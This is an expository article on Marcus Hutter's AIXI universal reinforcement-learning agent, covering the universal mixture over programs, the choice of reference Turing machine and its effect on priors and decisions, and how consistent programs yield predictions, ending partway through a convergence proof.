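# AIXI: Hutter's universal reinforcement learning agent and its reference Turing machine

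## The agent, its environment and the problem it solves

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. The definition specifies which action the agent takes in every possible situation. The agent treats every computer program as a possible description of its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. It discards the programs that its experience contradicts, predicts with the rest, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Marcus Hutter published the definition in 2000. It belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from rewards.

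No computer, however fast, can run AIXI, because it could never finish weighing every program. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Hutter (2003) justifies having such a definition with a thought experiment in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. With unlimited computing power, programming a machine to play perfect chess would be trivial, because the rules define winning and the machine could search through all the games. Programming one to drive a car or survive in the wild would still not be trivial, because nobody has written down exactly what the problem is, and Hutter offers AIXI as a way to do so.

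AIXI builds on earlier work. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff devised a universal method for predicting sequences of symbols, and in 1965 Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose the best action when the odds are known, is older still. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter combined Solomonoff's method with decision theory and called the result AIξ, after the Greek letter xi, which stands for the agent's beliefs. He set out the theory at length in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) teaches the prerequisites more gently and adds the progress made in the twenty years since. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and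 colleagues (2026), a group of fourteen that includes Hutter, take AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, but concede that a significant gap separates the theory from the way people build AI today.

### The loop between agent and environment

The agent interacts with its environment in cycles numbered from 1 to m. In cycle t the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The action might be a limb movement and the observation a camera image. The reward is a number, and the agent's only aim is to make the sum of its rewards large. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move.

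The history is the record of everything so far, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$ in order. (Hutter's early papers write y for actions and x for percepts.) A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history; it may also give probabilities for several actions. The environment is the counterpart on the other side of the loop. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it as a function that takes a history and the newest action and returns a probability for each possible percept. Multiplying these probabilities from cycle to cycle gives

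$$\mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

the probability that the environment μ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The double bar separates what the environment produces from what the agent supplies. The environment assigns probabilities only to the percepts, and the actions reach it from outside.

This notion of an environment is very broad. Its one firm restriction is that a percept cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes much more, usually that the next percept depends only on the present state and action. Here it may depend on the entire history, so a door can open in cycle 5,000 because the agent pressed a button in cycle 12. Hutter pictures the agent and environment as two machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, where the environment reads them, and the environment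 writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot see. The arrangement is symmetrical except that only the environment sends rewards.

### If the environment is known

Suppose the designer of an agent knows μ exactly. Then it is easy to state which policy is best. The value of a policy π in μ is the total reward that it can expect to collect there,

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_m\,],$$

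and the best policy is whichever one makes this number largest. Hutter calls the agent with that policy the AIμ model.

Suppose AIμ runs for two cycles and has two buttons, and only its first press counts. The left button gives a reward of 1 immediately. The right button gives a reward of 3 in the second cycle with probability one half, and otherwise nothing. The expected total reward is 1 for left and 1.5 for right, so AIμ presses right. An agent that maximised only its next reward would press left. Hutter remarks that such an agent would also play chess very badly, even if its reward after each move were a count of the pieces on the board.

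If there are finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, and μ is computable, a program could find AIμ's next action by checking every possibility, though this might take an extremely long time. This part is ordinary decision theory in a new notation, and Hutter claims no credit for it.

Designers seldom know μ. An agent that keeps returning to the same few situations can learn μ by trial and error, noting what tends to follow what. The agent in Hutter's 2003 exposition cannot rely on this method, because it exchanges about 2¹⁶ (65,536) bits with its environment in each cycle and runs for 2³² (about four billion) cycles. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pairs of action and percept, so the agent can try only a vanishing fraction of them and cannot count on meeting any of them twice. It therefore needs a substitute for μ from the first cycle on, one that lets it judge situations it has never met.

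### Machines, programs and priors

Hutter builds the stand-in out of computer programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape of cells that hold symbols, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite table of instructions. A typical instruction is "if the symbol under the head is a 0, write a 1, move one cell to the right and go to instruction 7". The usual view, which is a thesis and not a theorem, is that even this simple machine can compute anything a person could by following a fixed procedure.

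A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a coded copy of that machine's instruction table. Hutter's course slides for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* compare it to a personal computer with a Lisp interpreter, which behaves like a machine built for Lisp and can run any Lisp program. A program here is a string of 0s and 1s that the universal machine reads. The definition of AIXI requires one universal machine, called the reference machine U, which is chosen in advance and never changed. The length of a program q in bits is written ℓ(q).

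A program can act as an environment if it reads the agent's actions as they arrive and writes a percept after each one. For example, it could give a reward of 1 if the action repeats the previous action and 0 otherwise. Hutter assumes that the real world also behaves like something a computer could simulate. Genewein and colleagues describe that assumption as widely accepted but "not entirely undisputed", and mention Roger Penrose, who has suggested that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer can reproduce.

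Given many candidate programs, the agent has to decide how much credence to give each, and probability theory supplies part of the method. A hypothesis's prior probability is its credence before any evidence comes in, and its posterior probability is its credence afterwards. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying the prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that the results for all the hypotheses add up to one. For example, suppose a coin is either fair, with prior 0.9, or two-headed, with prior 0.1, and three tosses come up heads. The probability of three heads is 1/8 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed coin, so the products are 0.1125 and 0.1, and the posterior probability that the coin is two-headed is about 0.47.

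Bayes' rule does not determine the prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the choice matters because the evidence never rules out all hypotheses but one. Hutter's slides give the example of continuing the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Nearly everyone answers 5, but the formula $i^4 - 10i^3 + 35i^2 - 49i + 24$ also produces the first four terms and gives 29 as the fifth. Both rules fit the data equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer either. People prefer 5 because the rule behind it is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor. Hutter combines this with Epicurus's principle of keeping every theory that agrees with the observations. Following both principles means choosing a prior that gives every hypothesis some credence and simpler ones more.

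To turn this into mathematics one needs a measure of simplicity, and Kolmogorov's serves. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x:

$$K(x) = \min_p\,\{\,\ell(p) : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A string of one million ones has low complexity. A program can print it using a short loop and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write down, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. The record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no pattern that would allow a shorter program, so the program has to contain more or less the whole record, and the complexity is about a million bits. Most strings are like the coin record, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

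### From prediction to action

Solomonoff had already turned these ideas into a prior for sequences. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the reference machine's output begins with x when coin flips determine its program. A short program is far more likely to come up than a long one, so the prior favours strings with short programs, but every string that some program can produce has a nonzero probability. Solomonoff later proved that predictions made with this prior approach the true probabilities, provided that a computer could calculate them. After enough digits of π, for instance, the method predicts the next digit with high confidence.

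Prediction of this sort is passive. A forecaster who says "rain" and takes an umbrella does not change the weather, whereas a chess player's move changes the position in which the next move has to be made. Hutter's step was to let the programs read actions as well. In place of the total weight of all programs that print a given sequence, the extended prior uses the total weight of all programs that answer the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$ with the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$:

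$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})\,=\,e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

This ξ is the universal mixture. It has the same form as the μ of a known environment, except that its probabilities can add up to less than one. AIXI is the AIμ model with ξ in place of μ. The agent plans with the whole weighted collection of programs, never settling on one as the truth, and its experience changes the collection. Kim and Lee define the agent more generally as the best policy in a mixture of any countable class of environments, under any prior that gives each of them a positive probability. Hutter's agent is the case in which the class comes from all programs for U.

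Hutter writes the agent in a single line. In cycle t, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_t+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of one program, which halves with each extra bit of length. The sum in front of it adds the weights of all programs that, when fed the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The actions and percepts before cycle t have already occurred, and AIXI learns from them because any program that gets part of this history wrong adds nothing to the sum. *The AIXI Architecture*, by Bringsjord and Govindarajulu in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likens this process to an ideal scientist who starts with every possible theory and strikes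 out those that the data refute. The percepts from cycle t on are not yet known, and the weight that remains on each possible continuation measures how likely the agent considers it.

The square bracket holds the reward that such a continuation would bring. The sums and maxima in front of it alternate because the agent sees each cycle's percept before it chooses the next cycle's action. Each sum averages over the possible next percepts, and each maximum picks the best action given the percepts so far. The leftmost operator, arg max, returns the action with the highest expected reward, which the agent performs. The environment then produces a new percept, and the calculation repeats with the longer history. The programs in the formula are all deterministic, but a weighted collection of them can reproduce the behaviour of a random environment.

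Once the sets of possible actions and percepts are fixed, only the last cycle m and the reference machine U remain to be chosen in the formula. In 2003 Hutter considered the horizon, which m determines, to be the only nontrivial choice and described the dependence on U as slight. Genewein and colleagues note that many regard the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, because any universal machine can simulate any other with an interpreter of fixed size, but they say that in practice it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance".

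## The reference universal Turing machine and the weights it gives to programs

AIXI's formula weights each program by its length, which depends on the machine that runs it, just as a task that takes one line of Python may take fifty lines of assembly language. Choosing the reference machine U therefore amounts to choosing a programming language for the agent's hypotheses, and hypotheses that are shorter in that language start out more probable.

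There is no shortage of candidates. Because a Turing machine's table of instructions is finite, one can encode it as a string of bits, put the strings in order and number the machines $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, there are infinitely many universal machines, because there are infinitely many ways of encoding a Turing machine as a string. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, define a universal machine by two ingredients: a list of all Turing machines, and a code I that turns each position i in the list into a string of bits. For every i and every further string p, U imitates machine $T_i$ on the input p:

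$$U(I(i)\,p) = T_i(p).$$

This definition allows one designer to give a machine a three-bit code and another to give the same machine a 300-bit code.

### A machine that cannot read ahead

An ordinary Turing machine has its whole input available at the start. A program that stands in for an environment has to respond to actions one at a time, so Hutter uses what he calls chronological Turing machines. Such a machine shares two tapes with the agent, one for actions and one for percepts. Its heads move only to the right on these tapes, so it cannot revise a percept it has already written. It also has a private work tape, which serves as its memory and on which the head moves in both directions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) treats the program and the actions as separate inputs to the reference machine, so one can picture the program on its own tape.

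Hutter requires the reading head on each shared tape to stay to the left of the writing head, so a symbol must be on the tape before anything can read it. When the machine writes $e_t$, the cells for $a_{t+1}$ are still empty, so no percept can depend on a later action. The machine can still use earlier symbols because it can record them on its work tape.

Because the tape holds only 0s and 1s, the encoding must also show where one action ends and the next begins. Hutter therefore chooses code words for actions so that none is the beginning of another. Programs need the same property for a more important reason.

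### Why no program may begin with another

The weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ can serve as probabilities only if they sum to at most 1. If every bit string counted as a program, the sum would be infinite, because the $2^n$ strings of length n each have weight $2^{-n}$ and so contribute a total of 1 for every n. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, shows that Solomonoff's idea ran into this problem. If a machine ignores its input and always prints x, the code for that machine followed by any string is a program for x, so the total weight of x alone is infinite.

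The solution is to require each program to mark its own end. The head on the program tape moves only to the right, and the bits already read must determine whether the machine reads another. A string counts as a program only if the machine has read exactly that string when it finishes. If 001 is a program, 00110 cannot be one, because the machine finishes before it reaches the fourth bit. The programs therefore form a prefix-free set, meaning that no program is a prefix, or initial segment, of another. Bédard compares these programs to those in real programming languages, which have instructions to begin and end a program.

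For every prefix-free set of strings, the weights obey Kraft's inequality:

$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)} \le 1.$$

The proof assigns to each string q the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with q. This interval has length $2^{-\ell(q)}$. For the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, the intervals run from 0 to 1/2, 1/2 to 3/4, 3/4 to 7/8, and 7/8 to 1. Two intervals overlap only when one string is a prefix of the other, so the intervals of a prefix-free set don't overlap, and their total length is at most 1. In the example it is exactly 1. Adding 01 would mean the set was no longer prefix-free. The interval of 01, from 1/4 to 1/2, lies inside the interval of 0, and the weights would sum to 1.25.

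The converse of the inequality also holds. For any list of lengths whose weights add up to at most one, there is a prefix-free set of strings with those lengths. The designer of a reference machine therefore has a total weight of one to distribute among machines. Giving one machine a one-bit code uses half of that weight and leaves the other half for all the rest.

Marking the end of a program takes a few extra bits. For instance, a program that prints the record of a million coin tosses also has to encode the record's length, which has 20 binary digits. One of Bédard's simple codes puts twenty 1s and a 0 before those digits, so the length takes 41 bits, a small addition to the million bits of the record.

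Programs for environments raise a complication because the machine may keep responding to actions forever and never halt. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) gives the current textbook solution for sequences of bits. It counts p as a minimal program for an output if the machine has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of that output. The minimal programs for any one output again form a prefix-free set, so Kraft's inequality applies to them.

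### Weights as coin flips

The coin flips in Solomonoff's prior give a concrete picture of these weights. Whenever the machine needs another bit of program, a toss of a fair coin supplies it. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program q is one half multiplied by itself $\ell(q)$ times, which is $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A program of 10 bits comes up once in 1,024 attempts, and a program of 30 bits about once in a billion. Bédard replaces the proverbial monkey at a typewriter with a monkey at a computer. The universal mixture $\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is then the chance that the monkey's program answers the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$ with the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$. (Some of its programs stall, which is why the probabilities can add up to less than one.)

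The weight depends on how long a program is, even if a much shorter one does the same thing. One might expect $2^{-K(q)}$ here, with the complexity of the program in place of its length. Hutter explains that this is unnecessary, because for every program there is an equivalent one whose length is, up to a constant, the complexity of the original. The long-winded versions still count, and they add to the total. In an example of Bédard's, a string has three programs of the minimum length K and four that are one bit longer. Together they have the weight

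$$3\cdot 2^{-K} + 4\cdot 2^{-(K+1)} = 5\cdot 2^{-K},$$

five times the weight of a single shortest program. One might worry that for some strings this factor is enormous. For programs that print a string and stop, a result known as the coding theorem excludes that. There is one fixed number, the same for all strings, such that the total weight of a string's programs is never more than that number times the weight of its shortest program.

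### Two ways to write the mixture

So far ξ has been a sum over programs, each of which produces one definite record of percepts. Hutter also gives a second form, a weighted average of environments that assign probabilities:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

Here ν is any environment in a very large class, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that outputs ν's number in a fixed list of that class.

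The class consists of the lower semicomputable environments, which are those whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. For a given percept record, the program might print 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, and so on without end. The numbers never decrease, and they converge to the true probability. Once the program has printed 7/16, we know that the probability is at least 7/16, but in general not how much larger it is.

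Such probabilities arise from machines that run on coin flips. To find the chance that a machine's output begins with a given string, one can try more and more sequences of flips, run the machine longer on each, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a sequence p leads to that output. The running total can only rise, but some computations are always unfinished, and no general method can determine which of them will still add to it. Probabilities that a program can calculate to any desired accuracy are a special case, so the class includes every computable environment. Including the others lets Hutter list all lower semicomputable environments mechanically, and the mixture of them is itself a member of the class.

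It may seem odd that a sum over deterministic programs could contain random environments at all. The explanation is that a program can consist of two parts, a piece of code and a supply of bits for the code to use. Troiani and Murfet call programs of this kind samplers. Suppose a sampler has 30 bits of code, which make the machine read one more bit of the program in each cycle and show it to the agent as heads or tails. After t cycles, exactly one version of this program agrees with what the agent has seen, namely the 30 bits of code followed by the t results. It has the weight

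$$2^{-(30+t)} = 2^{-30}\cdot 2^{-t}.$$

The factor $2^{-30}$ is the prior weight of the hypothesis "a fair coin", and $2^{-t}$ is the probability that a fair coin gives this record. A biased coin works the same way. If the code reads two bits in each cycle and shows tails only when both are 0, three of the four possible pairs give heads. After one head, the programs consistent with the record have total weight $3\cdot 2^{-32}$, which is $2^{-30}$ times 3/4. Each program is deterministic, but the outcomes are random to the agent because it doesn't know the bits that have yet to be read.

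Wood and colleagues turn this observation into a general proof for sequences without actions. Every program that produces output on U has the form I(i)p, a machine's code followed by an input for that machine. The sum over programs whose output begins with x therefore splits into

$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)} = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_i(x),$$

where $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that machine $T_i$, fed with coin flips, produces an output that begins with x. Every lower semicomputable assignment of probabilities to non-empty strings appears among the $\lambda_i$. The sum over programs is thus a mixture of all of them, with weights that depend on the lengths of the machines' codes.

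These weights need not equal $2^{-K(\nu)}$. For example, if several machines in the list behave in the same way, the weight of the corresponding ν includes the weights of all their codes. For a given reference machine, the two formulas for ξ therefore generally give different values, though each is at most a constant multiple of the other. Leike and Hutter, who use both forms for environments with actions, describe them as "equivalent, but not necessarily equal".

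The difference disappears if the machine may vary. Wood and colleagues prove that the sums over programs for all universal machines form the same set of priors as the mixtures for all permissible weights, meaning weights that are positive, add up to at most one and can be approximated from below. To build a machine from given weights, they assign each environment codes whose lengths match its weight, which Kraft's inequality allows because the weights add up to at most one. For example, an environment with weight 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8 gets one code of two bits and one of three bits. The result is a universal machine whose sum over programs equals the desired mixture, without a constant factor.

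This result bears on how objective the prior is. A designer who wants an agent to start with 3/8 of its belief in a particular theory can either write that number into the prior or build a reference machine that has the same effect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which applies the universal prior to agents that learn alongside one another, acknowledges that adopting this prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding.

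### What changes when the machine changes

The usual defence of the universal prior is that this arbitrary choice has a limited effect. The defence rests on the invariance theorem: for any two universal machines U and V of the kind defined above, there is a number c such that for every string x

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

The proof uses a string s that makes U simulate V. Such a string exists because V is a Turing machine and therefore appears in U's list. The string is a compiler (strictly speaking, an interpreter), and U(sp) = V(p) for every program p. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then sp makes U print x, so $K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + \ell(s)$. A second compiler, which makes V simulate U, gives the corresponding inequality with the machines exchanged. Let c be the length of the longer compiler. Neither compiler depends on x, so the same c works for every string. The argument also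 holds with an environment in place of x.

The theorem does require that a machine can run another machine's programs unchanged, with only a fixed string added in front. Bédard mentions a universal machine that fails this condition because it accepts other machines' programs only in unary notation, which writes a number as that many 1s. On that machine, a 20-bit program becomes more than a million 1s, and no constant bounds the increase in length for all programs.

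A difference of c bits in length changes a program's weight by a factor of $2^c$. This factor is 1,024 for a 10-bit compiler, about $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit one, and about $10^{301}$ for a 1,000-bit one. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* interprets the inverse factor, $2^{-c}$, as the probability of guessing the compiler. This fits the picture of the monkey, which has to type the compiler by accident before it can type a V program on U.

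The effect on the odds between two hypotheses can be larger still, because one weight may rise while the other falls. Suppose c is 10, and the shortest programs for two environments A and B have these lengths:

| Environment | Length on U | Weight on U | Length on V | Weight on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | about 1 in a million | 30 bits | about 1 in a billion |
| B | 30 bits | about 1 in a billion | 20 bits | about 1 in a million |

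Moving from U to V changes each weight by a factor of 1,024. The odds go from 1,024 to 1 in favour of A to 1,024 to 1 in favour of B, so they change by a factor of about a million, or $2^{2c}$. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same bound, written $4^c$, for weights rescaled to add up to one. The rescaling can itself contribute a factor of $2^c$. The paper adds that the constants in its guarantees may be large because they grow exponentially with the length of the compiler.

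As early as 2000, Hutter wrote that his model "(slightly) depends on the choice of universal Turing machine", because the length of a program is defined only up to an additive constant. Another reason the field is usually unconcerned about this choice, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026), is that the theorems of algorithmic information theory hold for every universal machine.

### Why a harmless constant can change a decision

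That attitude is justified for long-run prediction. Suppose Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, and at each step we record how far the probability it gave to the correct bit fell short of 1. Hutter shows that the squares of these shortfalls, summed over the whole infinite sequence, total at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the sequence. Switching to a machine with a compiler of 1,000 bits raises this limit by at most 347, and the average increase per step shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer. In the example with A and B, ten observations that are each twice as probable under B as under A cancel A's head start of 1,024 to 1.

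The guarantee is much weaker for a limited number of predictions. Leike and Hutter note that the complexity of the sequence also bounds the number of wrong predictions, but that this bound is empty if the shortest program is longer than the number of predictions to be made. With 1,000 extra bits in the constant, the bound does not limit the errors in the first 1,000 predictions. An agent that acts must choose an action in every cycle, including the first, and it takes whichever looks best at the time. If A rewards one action and B another, the agents with machines U and V begin with different actions.

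The mistaken agent would eventually correct itself if evidence kept arriving, as it does for a forecaster, who sees the next day's weather whatever the forecast was. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose it has two buttons and 100 cycles. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button is either generous, giving a reward of 1 each time, or a trap that gives nothing and stops all rewards from then on. Assume that only two programs matter, one for each possibility. On U the generous program has 20 bits and the trap program has 22, so the odds are four to one that the right button is generous. Pressing right throughout then has an expected total reward of 80, against 50 for pressing left, so the agent presses right.

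On V the two program lengths are swapped. The right button is now worth an expected 20, so the agent presses left. It receives 0.5, as both programs predicted, so their relative weights stay the same and it keeps pressing left to the end. If the right button was generous, the agent has collected 50 when it could have had 100. If it had seen someone else press that button once, it would have known which program was correct. Over m cycles the loss is m/2, so a two-bit difference in program length leads to a loss that grows without limit as m increases. The agent with machine U also does badly if the button is a trap, because it loses everything on its first press.

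Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem, because the agent does not explore enough to overcome its initial bias. They construct reference machines on which it behaves very badly. This is consistent with the invariance theorem for program lengths. Those lengths still differ by at most c between machines, but a bounded difference in lengths does not imply a bounded difference in rewards.

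One response is to settle on a single machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would converge on because it stands out. People could still write programs in their preferred language and attach an interpreter for the common machine. The paper argues that the exact choice of machine matters little if it keeps the important interpreters short. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that researchers have also looked for a machine that is natural in its own right, so far without success. With a common machine, everyone in the two-button example would agree on which program has 20 bits and which has 22, but the agent would know no more about whether the right button is a trap.

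## The programs that reproduce the history, and the predictions they make

The reference machine fixes the weight of every program before the first cycle. These weights never change afterwards, and AIXI learns only by discarding programs. Hutter calls a program consistent with the history if, when fed the actions taken so far, it outputs exactly the percepts received so far. At the start of cycle t the consistent programs form the set

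$$Q_t = \{\,q : U(q,\,a_{1:t-1}) = e_{1:t-1}\,\}.$$

The programs that reproduce the history, together with their weights, are the agent's whole model of its environment. In cycle 1 the set contains every program, because there is no history to reproduce yet. Each percept then removes the programs that output something else. A removed program never returns, because every later history includes the percept it got wrong.

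The set also never becomes empty, so the agent always has some hypothesis left. For any finite history, there is a program that contains a list of all the history's percepts and prints them one by one. The list can continue in any way after that. Such programs are long and carry little weight.

### Four programs on a toy machine

A machine with four programs can illustrate the procedure. It is not universal, because it cannot simulate other machines. Its programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, the prefix-free set used earlier to illustrate Kraft's inequality, and their weights add up to one. The agent has two actions, s and t. The observation is always the same, so only the rewards matter.

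| Program | Code | Weight | Reward after s | Reward after t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| P2 | 10 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| P3 | 110 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| P4 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/2 in cycle 1, then 0 | 0 |

In cycle 1 the agent takes action s and receives a reward of 1/2. P3 would have given 0, so it drops out. The other three have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8. Dividing each by 7/8 gives posterior probabilities of 4/7 for P1, 2/7 for P2 and 1/7 for P4.

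This is Bayes' rule for programs that give every percept a probability of either 1 or 0. Multiplying a program's weight by 1 leaves it alone, and multiplying it by 0 removes the program. For a program q in $Q_t$, the posterior probability is therefore

$$w(q) = \frac{2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q'\in Q_t}2^{-\ell(q')}}.$$

P1 is still twice as probable as P2, as it was before the reward arrived. The ratio between any two programs stays the same as long as both reproduce the history, so a preference that came from the choice of reference machine persists until a percept rules one of them out. Hutter's one-line formula for AIXI's action omits the division that normalizes the probabilities. The denominator is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

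If the agent had taken action t, a reward of 0 would have removed P2 and left P1, P3 and P4 with probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and a reward of 1 would have left only P2. A reward of 1 after s would have removed all four programs, but on a universal machine some program always remains.

### The probability of the next percept

To predict, the agent asks how much of the surviving weight would still survive if a certain percept came next. After the action $a_t$, the percept $e_t$ has the probability

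$$\xi(e_t \mid a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}a_t) = \frac{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t-1}\,\|\,a_{1:t-1})}.$$

The denominator is the total weight of the programs consistent with the history, and the numerator is the total weight of those that also output $e_t$ when given $a_t$.

In cycle 2 of the toy example, P1 and P2 give a reward of 1/2 after s, and P4 gives 0, so the probability of receiving 1/2 after s is 4/7 + 2/7 = 6/7. After t, only P2 gives a reward of 1, so the probability of receiving 1 is 2/7 and the probability of receiving 0 is 5/7. An agent that used only the most probable program, P1, would be certain that t gives a reward of 0. Keeping all the surviving programs retains the 2/7 probability that t gives the higher reward in this cycle. The choice between s and t also depends on the cycles that follow.

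Elimination also works in random environments. In the 30-bit sampler for coin tosses from the previous section, half of the continuations give heads and half give tails, so every toss removes half of the remaining weight of the hypothesis "a fair coin". For a coin that lands heads three times in four, a head removes a quarter of the weight and a tail removes three quarters. If the tosses come up heads, heads, heads, tails, the fair coin keeps 1/16 of its original weight and the biased coin keeps 27/256. The odds shift toward the biased coin by a factor of about 1.7, but neither hypothesis is eliminated. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that a wrong percept immediately falsifies a deterministic environment, whereas an unlikely percept only lowers the agent's belief in a random one.

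### What counts as evidence

A consistent program has to match the percepts bit for bit. If a percept is a camera image, a program that gets one pixel wrong is excluded. In a noisy world, no simple rule fixes every pixel. Hutter expects the complexity of the percepts to grow in proportion to the number of cycles because of such noise, while the rules of the world remain highly compressible. The consistent programs then have to contain the noise as well as the rules, so they get longer in every cycle. But if two sets of rules treat the same pixels as pure noise, both need the same number of extra bits for them, so the noise does not change the odds between them.

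Programs must reproduce the rewards too, since each percept contains one. Two programs might both simulate a chess opponent perfectly and differ only in the reward for a draw, with one giving 0 and the other 1/2. Both fit the history until a game ends in a draw, when the reward rules out one of them. The agent thus learns what it gets rewarded for in the same way as it learns how the pieces move. A rule about rewards also adds to a program's length, so AIXI begins with a preference for simple ones.

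A program reads the agent's actions but never outputs them, so it cannot predict one incorrectly. When the agent takes action s, every program keeps its weight until the reward arrives.

The distinction matters whenever an agent could mistake its own action for evidence. Suppose an agent faces one of two gambling machines and considers them equally likely. Button s pays on the first machine and button t on the second, and nine in ten experienced players press the button that pays. If the agent pressed s and then treated its own press like that of an experienced player, it would raise the probability of the first machine from 0.5 to 0.9. It would then expect to win only because it had pressed s. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes this error in sequence models, which can choose actions by predicting what comes next in a record of behaviour. Such a model "mistakes its own actions for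 evidence about the task". The paper proposes treating each action, once chosen, as an intervention from outside. AIXI is defined to do this, so in the gambling example its odds would stay even until it saw whether the machine paid.

### How quickly the predictions improve

Elimination leads to good predictions because the total weight is finite. In a deterministic environment that some program reproduces forever, every other program either keeps giving the right percepts, which does no harm, or makes a mistake in some cycle and drops out. The combined weight of the programs that have yet to make their first mistake shrinks to zero over time, so the probability of the correct percept approaches one.

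*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) applies the corresponding result for sequences to the old question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If each 0 stands for a sunrise, then after a long enough run of 0s the universal prior gives a probability close to one that the 0s will continue forever.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows why the number of wrong predictions is limited. If the agent always guesses the percept it considers most probable, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the surviving weight, because the percept that did occur had at most half of it. The weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-\ell(q)}$, the weight of a program q that reproduces the environment, because q always survives. The weight can therefore halve at most $\ell(q)$ times. In an environment that a 1,000-bit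 program reproduces, the agent makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, even if each percept is an image with millions of pixels.

In a random environment even someone who knows μ will often guess wrong, so the fair test is how far the agent's probabilities are from the true ones. For random sequences of bits, Solomonoff proved in 1978 a bound of the same form as the one for computable sequences. Let μ be any computable distribution from which the sequence comes, and write $x_{<t}$ for the bits before step t. Then

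$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right]\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+O(1).$$

The expression in square brackets is the squared error in the probability that the next bit is 0. The term O(1) is a constant that does not depend on μ. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the expected squared errors over the infinite sequence add up to at most about 347, apart from that constant. The bound depends on the complexity of the rules that generate the data, so it holds however noisy the data are.

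Hutter's proof of the version for agents has three main steps. First, the universal mixture contains μ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so up to a constant factor

$$\xi(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n}) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n}).$$

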